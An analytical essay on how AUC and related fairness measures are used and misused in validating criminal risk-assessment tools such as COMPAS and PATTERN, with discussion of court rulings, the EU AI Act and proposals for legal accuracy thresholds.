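Northpointe had used a similar argument for COMPAS in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the investigative news organization ProPublica, had found that among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe responded with a critique. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, report that the company's case rested partly on "accuracy equity", meaning similar AUCs for Black and white defendants, as well as on calibration and predictive values.

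In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed its ROC curves. COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and ProPublica found clear differences between the groups when it plotted the curves unsmoothed. That is a fair criticism of the graphs, but equal AUCs would not show that COMPAS treats the groups fairly even if the curves were identical.

Suppose staff added 10 points to every Black man's score on PATTERN's general scale. A Black man with 35 points would move from low to medium risk and lose the faster rate of credit toward early release. The AUC for Black men would not change, because each Black reoffender would still outrank the same Black non-reoffenders. Comparing AUCs across racial groups would therefore not reveal this deliberate penalty.

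### The same AUC with different false positive rates

Equal AUCs can hide a large difference between groups even when nobody has tampered with the scores. Suppose groups X and Y each have 1,000 people, and their scores follow the bell-curve model from the section on Cohen's effect sizes. In group X 40% reoffend, and in group Y 50% do. In both groups, reoffenders score .8 standard deviations above non-reoffenders on average, so both AUCs are .71. But reoffenders and non-reoffenders alike score half a standard deviation higher on average in group Y than in group X.

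The higher scores in group Y are accurate. At any given score, the chance of reoffending is almost the same in both groups, because the half standard deviation gap in scores offsets the difference in base rates. The table shows the results when a court uses one cut-off for everybody.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | .71 | .71 |
| Risk of a person exactly at the cut-off | 49% | 49% |
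| Reoffenders flagged | 193 of 400 (48%) | 338 of 500 (68%) |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 120 of 600 (20%) | 183 of 500 (37%) |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 62% | 65% |

A person in group Y who would not have reoffended is nearly twice as likely to be flagged as one in group X. Neither the AUCs nor the calibration shows this difference.

The example also shows a mistake in ProPublica's reply. ProPublica calculated likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders flagged by the share of non-reoffenders flagged, and found a lower ratio for Black defendants. From this it concluded that a high-scoring white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a high-scoring Black one. In the table, the ratio is 2.4 for group X and 1.8 for group Y, yet flagged people in group Y are slightly more likely to reoffend. A likelihood ratio doesn't account for the base rate, so it can't support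 ProPublica's conclusion by itself.

### Comparing people from different groups

Group AUCs also leave out many of the comparisons that matter to a court. Groups X and Y together have 900 reoffenders and 1,100 non-reoffenders, which makes 990,000 pairs with one of each. In 500,000 of those pairs, the two people come from different groups, so neither group's AUC includes them.

Kallus and Zhou proposed a measure for them, the cross-group AUC. It is the chance that a random reoffender from one group scores higher than a random non-reoffender from the other. With bell-curve scores, it equals

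cross-group AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the reoffenders' scores in one group, and m₀ and s₀ are those of the non-reoffenders in the other. A reoffender from group Y outranks a non-reoffender from group X 82% of the time. A reoffender from group X outranks a non-reoffender from group Y only 58% of the time.

The researchers found nearly the same pattern in real data. They trained their own model on the records of 6,167 people in the COMPAS dataset because COMPAS itself gives only ten possible scores and they wanted finer ones. The AUC was .737 for Black defendants and .701 for white defendants, so the within-group AUCs would suggest that the model worked slightly better for Black people. But the model ranked Black reoffenders as riskier than white non-reoffenders 81.3% of the time, and white reoffenders as riskier than Black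 non-reoffenders only 60.4% of the time. Fifteen white reoffenders had lower risk scores than nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite this work against the claim that PATTERN is neutral, and attribute the problem to the AUC's failure to measure how well a model's predictions fit. The AUC does have that weakness, as the 10-point penalty shows, but it doesn't explain the gap in Kallus and Zhou's model, which was well calibrated for both groups.

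For the same reason, a gap in cross-group AUCs doesn't prove that a tool is biased. The gap between groups X and Y is slightly larger than the one in the COMPAS data, even though the tool correctly estimates the risk of everyone in X and Y. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating the gap as wrong depends on the moral premise that innocent people from each group should face similar chances of being misranked. They offer the measure as a way to find possible problems.

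They also tested a remedy, which was to transform Black defendants' scores. This brought the two cross-group AUCs to .724 and .716 and lowered the overall AUC only from .743 to .730. The transformation did not change the order of defendants within each group, so the within-group AUCs stayed the same. But the original scores were well calibrated, so after the transformation the same score would no longer mean the same risk for Black and white defendants.

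### The reply from unequal base rates

Defenders of risk tools argue that unequal false positive rates are often a consequence of unequal base rates. The arithmetic supports them. For any tool and any cut-off,

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) / PPV × p / (1 − p)

where PPV is the positive predictive value and p is the base rate. Suppose a tool catches 60% of reoffenders in both groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Its false positive rate must then be 27% in a group where 40% reoffend and 40% in a group where half do. Unless a tool makes no errors, it can't equalize all three measures across groups with different base rates.

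A court could equalize the false positive rates by using a separate cut-off for each group. To flag only 20% of group Y's non-reoffenders, it would have to raise that group's cut-off to a 59% risk. It would then flag someone from group X with a 50% risk but not someone from group Y with a 55% risk. Kallus and Zhou note that legal limits on treating people differently by group tend to require the same cut-off for everyone.

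Different base rates can produce a gap in false positive rates, so the gap alone doesn't prove that a tool is biased. But this explanation doesn't show that equal AUCs are evidence of fair treatment, because it assumes that scores mean the same thing in each group, and that has to be checked separately. The gap is also still harmful, because people who would not have reoffended are wrongly detained even when their group's base rate explains the error.

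### What later reviews of PATTERN found

The 2023 review of PATTERN, which the National Institute of Justice published in August 2024, reports AUCs by racial group alongside other measures. The table gives its three-year results for Black and white people. It counts people rated medium or high risk as flagged, and the last column compares the reoffending rates of Black and white people with the same score.

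| Scale and group | AUC | Base rate | False positive rate | PPV | Black people's reoffending, same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, white men | .799 | 43.2% | 19% | 72% | |
| General, Black men | .753 | 50.0% | 41% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| General, white women | .775 | 34.2% | 11% | 63% | |
| General, Black women | .783 | 26.6% | 13% | 54% | 7.9 points lower |
| Violence, white men | .790 | 13.0% | 29% | 27% | |
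| Violence, Black men | .744 | 24.8% | 47% | 36% | 4.9 points higher |

The women's general scale is the clearest evidence against the 2020 argument. Its AUCs for Black and white women are almost identical, and the one for Black women is slightly higher. Yet the scale overestimates risk more for Black women than for Black men. Base rates don't explain the errors either, since Black women reoffended less often than white women, but among women who did not reoffend, the tool still flagged a slightly larger share of Black women.

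Among men, both explanations seem to apply to the general scale. In the bell-curve model, the medium-risk cut-off corresponds to a risk of about 52% for white men and 44% for Black men. With a 52% cut-off for both groups, the tool would have flagged about 29% of the Black men who did not reoffend instead of 41%. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the 22-point gap comes from overestimating Black men's risk, and the rest comes from the different base rates and the tool's weaker ranking of Black men.

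The violence scale has a gap nearly as large, at 18 points, but it underestimates Black men's risk. A reader who saw only the false positive rates would probably suspect the same fault in both scales, although their errors run in opposite directions. In their defense of the AUC, Baker and colleagues agree that validating a tool by AUC does little to prevent unequal performance across groups, but they say the same of other common measures and recommend reporting measures of bias alongside the AUC.

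The AUCs for Black and white men also differ in this review, and their confidence intervals don't overlap on either scale. That difference alone wouldn't show unfairness, because white men's general scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points against 19.6 for Black men, and a tool can rank a more varied group more easily. Bias can also be present when the AUCs are equal.

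The smaller groups had larger errors. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, and 53% of the Native American men rated minimum or low risk reoffended. Their AUC was .734, which is strong by the institute's benchmark.

The department's consultants had earlier run the same test on the original data for PATTERN 1.2, the version described in the January 2020 report, and found similar overestimates. The tool was therefore already overestimating Black, Hispanic and Asian people's general risk when the department called it neutral. Unlike group AUCs, the test compares people who have the same score.

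The institute now calls this disparity its leading concern about PATTERN. The Justice Department's changes to the cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact, but the overestimate for Black men grew between the last two groups the institute studied. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a journal article co-written by two of the institute's consultants, lists racial and ethnic neutrality as a separate test from predictive strength. The 2020 report had treated predictive strength as evidence of neutrality.

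### Bias in the arrest records

None of the measures in the table can detect bias in the arrests. Suppose that 55% of the people in each group commit a new crime, but police catch 73% of the offenders in group X and 91% of those in group Y. The recorded base rates would be about 40% and 50%, as in the example. A tool could match those records perfectly, with equal AUCs and equal calibration, and still give group Y higher scores for the same conduct.

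The base-rate reply is weaker if this is happening, because part of the difference in base rates would come from policing. Nobody can tell from the tool's own data how large that part is. The National Institute of Justice accepts that its records may be biased, and says it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a difference between groups is real.

In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reoffending by new convictions instead of arrests. The institute expected this could reduce some of the disparity but did not know when the data would be ready. Using convictions would exclude arrests that courts found baseless, but it would still miss crimes for which police never arrested anyone, so a group that police watch less closely would still look safer than it is.

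## Who should set the standard, and whether to use verbal grades at all

Statisticians can measure how well a tool ranks people, but how well it must rank them before a court may act on its scores is a legal question, and the law has mostly left it open. American courts have accepted risk scores without setting a minimum AUC, and the statutes that call for "validated" tools tend not to give one either. Verbal grades have taken the place of a legal minimum. Researchers have several ideas for replacing these grades, but under each one somebody must still decide how many errors are acceptable.

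### When a court will hear the evidence

American judges mostly use one of two tests for expert evidence. Under the older one, *Frye*, they consider whether specialists generally accept a method as reliable. *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, gives judges a list of questions, including whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs.

The law professor Christopher Slobogin argues in *Dangerousness and Expertise Redux* that predictions of dangerousness pass either test, with some caveats, because they do better than chance. On that view, almost any AUC reliably above .5 would be enough. But he calls the value of such predictions as evidence "admittedly weak" and would still exclude them whenever the prejudice they cause outweighs that value.

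Slobogin has since written a primer for judges and parole boards, which reached the Vermont legislature as testimony in 2021. In it he reports the .56, .64 and .71 boundaries of the corrections scale and says that the law should determine the threshold. He thinks the AUC bears on relevance, meaning whether a score gives the court any information about the person. The key measure for him is how often people in the same risk category reoffend. This division seems right, because a court deciding whether somebody is "likely" to reoffend needs a probability of reoffending, which an AUC doesn't provide.

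The Kansas Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Care and Treatment of Matthew C. Cone* (2019) shows how easily an AUC can be mistaken for an error rate. Cone was about to finish a 36-month sentence for soliciting a child, and the state wanted to commit him to a hospital. It had to prove that a mental abnormality or personality defect made him likely to commit repeated acts of sexual violence. Its experts relied partly on the Static-99R and the related Static-2002R. Cone objected that neither tool had a known rate of error. A psychologist testifying for the state replied that the Static-99R had an AUC of .72 and the Static-2002R one of .75, and correctly explained what an AUC is. The court accepted this as "a quantifiable rate of error".

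With an AUC of .72, the remaining 28% is a share of pairs, though it does seem to suggest that the tool is wrong 28% of the time. The state's experts gave Cone a 5 and a 6 on the Static-99R, which put his risk of reoffending between 13.8% and 23%. If the state committed everybody with those scores, 77% to 86% of them would not have reoffended, by the tool's own estimates. On the Static-2002R, where both experts gave him an 8, the figure is 60% to 71%. These shares of people who would not have reoffended are somewhat too high, because the estimates leave out undetected offences. They are the error rates that matter to Cone, and he could not have worked them out from the AUC.

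The ruling is narrower than it looks because the justices asked only whether the trial judge had abused the discretion judges have over expert evidence. They thought Cone's complaint concerned the tools' credibility, which a jury can weigh. The jury also heard diagnoses and interview results. The state's psychologist admitted that the 72% could not be applied to a single case and described the scores as a starting point.

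When judges exclude a tool, a low AUC isn't necessarily the reason. In *Matter of State of New York v Rosado*, Riviezzo (2009) kept the Static-99 out of a commitment trial in the Bronx at the request of the state, which was seeking the commitment. The opinion ties the decision to the unusual structure of New York's proceedings. In 2012 a Wisconsin county judge excluded the Static-99R because one of its developers had not handed over data, but admitted the original Static-99 and another, less accurate tool.

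### *Loomis* and "the conventional standard"

Sentencing judges don't have to apply either test. In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case about COMPAS, the defendant argued that the tool would fail *Daubert*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to consider the point because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. A tool can therefore influence a prison sentence even if no one has shown a court its error rate.

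Loomis had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, so the justices looked at the research anyway. A 2007 report for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 validation study, also from California, called it reliable. The justices wrote that in the later study the general recidivism scale achieved "the value of .70, which is the conventional standard", and that the violence scale did not.

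That passage is the closest the court came to setting a minimum, but the court didn't specify what the .70 measures. The figure is almost certainly an AUC, although elsewhere in the opinion .70 refers to internal consistency, which is how well a tool's questions agree with one another. The only source the passage cites for the convention is the California study. The court also attached no consequence to missing the standard. The violence scale had missed it, but the cautions the justices went on to require don't distinguish between the scales.

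In a footnote the justices wrote that they were "not in a position to evaluate" the reliability of the research. According to another footnote, the state had cited a guide for courts that described the predictive validity of COMPAS as "moderate", with scores from .50 to .73. If those scores are AUCs, the lowest is no better than chance, so the justices might have wanted help evaluating the research.

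So the court required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet checked the tool on people in Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it may rate minority defendants too high, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The court also ruled that a score may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether a person goes to prison. These limits are sensible, but a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" still doesn't know whether to expect 20 or 60 wrong flags in every 100.

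### Accuracy duties without a number

The *Loomis* opinion lists other states' laws on risk assessment at sentencing. Ohio's requires the prison department to choose a single "validated" tool, and Louisiana's lets some courts use a validated tool. As the opinion presents them, neither law sets a minimum accuracy for the tool, and California's 2019 pretrial statute, described earlier, doesn't either, so an agency can comply by measuring the AUC, whatever the result.

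The European Union's AI Act goes a little further. As adopted in 2024, it classifies systems that help law enforcement assess a person's risk of reoffending as "high-risk", and Article 15 requires such systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Developers must state that level, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer could declare an AUC of .58 and it would be up to a regulator to object. It is also unclear whether a seven-question checklist counts as an AI system.

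These duties don't apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation has moved the main deadline for such systems back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time.

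Leaving out a fixed AUC may have been wise, because it lets "appropriate" mean one thing for a reminder service and another for detention. But somebody has to decide what it means for each use, and until they do, most officials have only the adjectives in validation reports to guide them.

### What a target does to published AUCs

Fixed grades also give researchers a target. White and colleagues suspected that medical researchers were adjusting their analyses until the AUC passed .7, .8 or .9. To test this, they wrote a program that extracted 306,888 AUC values, including the ends of confidence intervals, from 96,986 abstracts. They then left out the interval ends, sorted the remaining AUCs into bins .01 wide and compared the counts with a smooth curve.

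Honestly reported AUCs should form a smooth distribution, because nothing about disease makes an AUC of .81 more likely than one of .79. White and colleagues found clear excesses just above all three thresholds and shortfalls just below them, thousands of unexpected values in total. They list several ways researchers could get an AUC over a threshold, such as dropping patients who don't fit the model, trying several outcomes, or rounding .79 up to .8.

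Journals could have caused the same pattern by rejecting papers with disappointing AUCs. To check, the researchers looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, and found a similar jump above .8. This suggests that the pattern comes more from authors than from editors, though it can't rule out that authors never submit their weaker results. The study shows that the grades affect the reported AUCs, but it can't show that any particular paper is wrong.

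This evidence all comes from medicine. Nobody seems to have run the same test on criminal risk assessment, and it would be hard to do. Suppose that 6% of all published AUCs for these tools ought to fall between .71 and .72, and that researchers steering their analyses toward better results had raised that number by a fifth. Telling the excess from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 3,750 AUCs, but Fazel and colleagues found 36 studies of the main sentencing tools.

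If someone did collect enough AUCs, the test would be clearer than the medical one. Researchers may favor .70 because it is a round number, regardless of its label. They have no such reason to favor .71 or .64, so a cluster of results at either value would be strong evidence that the corrections scale had influenced them.

The effect may be smaller here, because many of the medical papers build new models, and researchers can keep changing a model while they build it. A county that validates an existing tool can't add questions or alter the weights, but it can still choose the outcome, the length of follow-up and whether to use total scores or risk categories. As shown in an earlier section, any of these choices can move an AUC across a grade boundary. One of White and colleagues' recommendations, a protocol that fixes such choices in advance, would take a county very little effort.

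### What readers do with a bare number

The simplest proposal is to report the AUC without a label, as Rice and Harris suggested long ago for effect sizes. That removes the conflict between the grading scales and leaves no grade to aim for.

A serious objection to dropping verbal grades is that judges, wardens and county commissioners need some verbal guide, and if researchers don't supply one, readers will supply their own. Many Americans who see .72 will think of a C on a school test, so deleting "excellent" could in practice replace the corrections scale with the school-mark scale. Others will think that 72% of the predictions are right. In *Cone*, a witness gave the correct definition and the court still took the AUC for an error rate, so a number can be misread even when it is properly explained.

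But a grade would not have prevented that mistake. If the psychologist had called the AUC "excellent", the court would have had even less reason to ask how many people with Cone's scores go on to reoffend. Lay readers need words that explain the number, and a grade only rates it. A report could say that the tool ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender 72 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing and an average of 64 for the LSI-R in large independent studies. Lay readers could follow that sentence and see what is being compared.

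There is little evidence about how officials interpret the grades. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports studies of judges' decisions and attitudes and examines why decision-makers so often fail to use risk tools consistently, but it concerns the tools rather than the adjectives in validation reports. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges given the same case and the same tool decide differently when its accuracy is described as "excellent", as "fair" or as a count of right and wrong flags. Without such a test, the claim that grades mislead judges and the claim that judges need them both rest mostly on intuition.

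A second proposal keeps the grades but ties each one to a stated use, so that a tool might be "adequate for ordering a waiting list" and "inadequate for detention". This fits the view, shared by critics and defenders of the AUC, that no AUC is good enough for every use. The South Dakota report comes close to this approach when it advises the county to use a weak score, if at all, to offer help and not to set release conditions.

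The drawback is that one tool ends up with several grades, each of which needs its own evidence and has to be revisited when the use changes. A researcher who writes "adequate for detention" is also deciding, without the authority to do so, how many people a county may wrongly jail.

### Reporting more than the AUC

A third group of proposals keeps the AUC and adds to it. In 2014 Jay Singh and others published the RAGEE statement, which the EQUATOR Network lists as *Reporting guidance for violence risk assessment predictive validity studies*. It was a response to the call for standard reporting that Singh and colleagues had made the year before. Such guidance covers what a study should report and doesn't set a pass mark.

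Progress since then has been slow. Fazel's and Ogonah's teams found in their reviews that hardly any studies report calibration, although some of those studies are older than the guidance. Reviewers, at least, now look at more than discrimination. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), for example, also assessed calibration and practical usefulness when they reviewed 38 studies of machine-learning models for predicting violence.

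The most developed version comes from medicine. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compare 32 measures and recommend reporting four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which sets predicted risks against observed rates
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome
- a measure of usefulness, such as net benefit

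They defend the AUC against the criticism that it is misleading when an outcome is rare. They also say that no AUC is high enough to justify calling a model "useful", because the AUC doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

Their own example makes the point well. A model called ADNEX estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, and in a test on 894 women its AUC was .91, which earns the top grade on every scale in this reference that labels so high a value. Yet there were 23% more malignant tumors than it had predicted. Its usefulness also depends on a threshold. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery when the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Net benefit puts that judgment into a formula:

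net benefit = right flags / N − (wrong flags / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of people and t is the threshold.

1. At 10%, the model flagged 414 women with malignant tumors and 164 with benign ones.
2. The weight t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or about .443.
3. Operating on all 894 women, of whom 434 had malignant tumors, would give 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9, or about .428.

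Using the model is equivalent to performing about 1.4 more necessary operations per 100 women, with no more unnecessary ones. This benefit is real but modest for an AUC of .91, because nearly half the women had cancer, and missing it is so much worse than operating needlessly that operating on everyone is already a strong policy.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC, which Baker and colleagues had suggested for courts that care about only part of the curve, arguing that a tolerable false positive rate can't be set without knowing the base rate. The 1,000-person example in an earlier section supports this. With the same 20% of non-reoffenders flagged, correct flags far outnumbered incorrect ones at a base rate of 50%, but at 3% there were about 13 incorrect flags for each correct one. A 20% limit on the false positive rate would treat both situations as equally acceptable.

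Courts should depart from Van Calster and colleagues' advice in one respect, by treating the share of flagged people who have the outcome as close to essential, for Slobogin's reason, rather than optional. It is also the easiest figure to put into words, and it needs no adjective. Of every 100 men whom PATTERN's violence scale rates high risk, about 39 are rearrested for violence within three years and 61 are not.

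The drawbacks are mostly practical. Early guidance for such studies suggested at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome. A county where 30% of defendants reoffend would need to follow up to 670 people, which is feasible. For violence with a base rate of 3%, it would need up to 6,700, which many counties could never reach. They would have to pool their data with others or admit that they don't know how well the tool predicts violence. Busy officials may also skip parts of a longer report, such as the calibration plot, and look for a summary word anyway.

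### A threshold written into law

In medicine, clinicians and patients can help set the threshold that net benefit requires. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians in several countries produced a range of 5% to 40% for ovarian surgery, and they accept that the right value may vary with the patient's preferences. It makes sense to ask the patient, because she is the one who would undergo an unnecessary operation or benefit from a necessary one.

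A defendant is in a different position, because detention harms the person who is flagged, rightly or wrongly, while the benefit goes mainly to potential victims. Neither defendants nor victims can be left to decide how to weigh that harm against that benefit, and a panel of psychologists has no special claim to do so. This is the best argument for letting legislators decide, since they already set the maximum sentence for robbery and how certain a jury has to be.

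A legislature could require a minimum AUC, but that would be a poor choice. A minimum of .70 would exclude the LSI-R and the Static-99 on their pooled results and return many judges to unaided judgment, which ranks people less well. A tool that gives the same estimates in both settings could also fail in a prison and pass in the community, because prisoners resemble one another more. And a legal minimum would tempt researchers even more than a published label such as "good" does to keep adjusting an analysis until the tool passes.

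A minimum reoffending rate for the people flagged is a better standard because it concerns the decision itself, and people can debate it without understanding ROC curves. Suppose Congress ruled that nobody could lose credits toward early release because of a risk of violence below 25%. PATTERN's high category, at 38.7%, would meet that minimum but its medium category, at 21.1%, would not, so the rule that now treats the two alike would have to change. If Congress chose 50%, neither category would qualify.

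Agencies could get around such a law by redrawing their categories. If a medium group's rate of 21% is too low, merging it with the high group gives a combined rate of 32%, and the prison service could then legally treat men well below the limit as high risk. To prevent this, the law would have to apply to each score, or at least to narrow bands. The rates also come from arrest records, which have the problems described in the previous section, and they change over time, so the law would need to require regular checks. Legislators might also set the number in anger after a notorious crime. But a bad number in a statute is public and legislators can repeal it, whereas hardly anyone can vote on a boundary in the notes to a table.

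Another objection is that a group's rate gives no information about any one person. Cone's own expert refused to use the Static tools for this reason, and in *Loomis* a defense expert compared COMPAS to the way insurers assess groups of drivers or policyholders. A 23% rate doesn't show whether Cone is among the 23. But a psychologist who forms an opinion in an interview also draws on experience of other people, and doesn't give a rate that anybody can check. The objection supports the Wisconsin court's ruling that a score can't decide a case alone, but it is a weak reason to prefer evidence whose error rate is unknown.

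Legislatures have generally set the standard in words rather than numbers. Kansas law requires that a person be "likely" to commit repeated acts of sexual violence, and a jury found that Cone was, after hearing estimates that ranged from about 14% to 40%. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, those estimates weighed against commitment, and the rest of the evidence had to outweigh them. If it means a lower probability, perhaps because the harm is so grave, the legislature could say so in the statute. A validation report could then state in plain words whether the people a tool flags reach the level the law requires, and a judge with no training in statistics could use that verbal guide.
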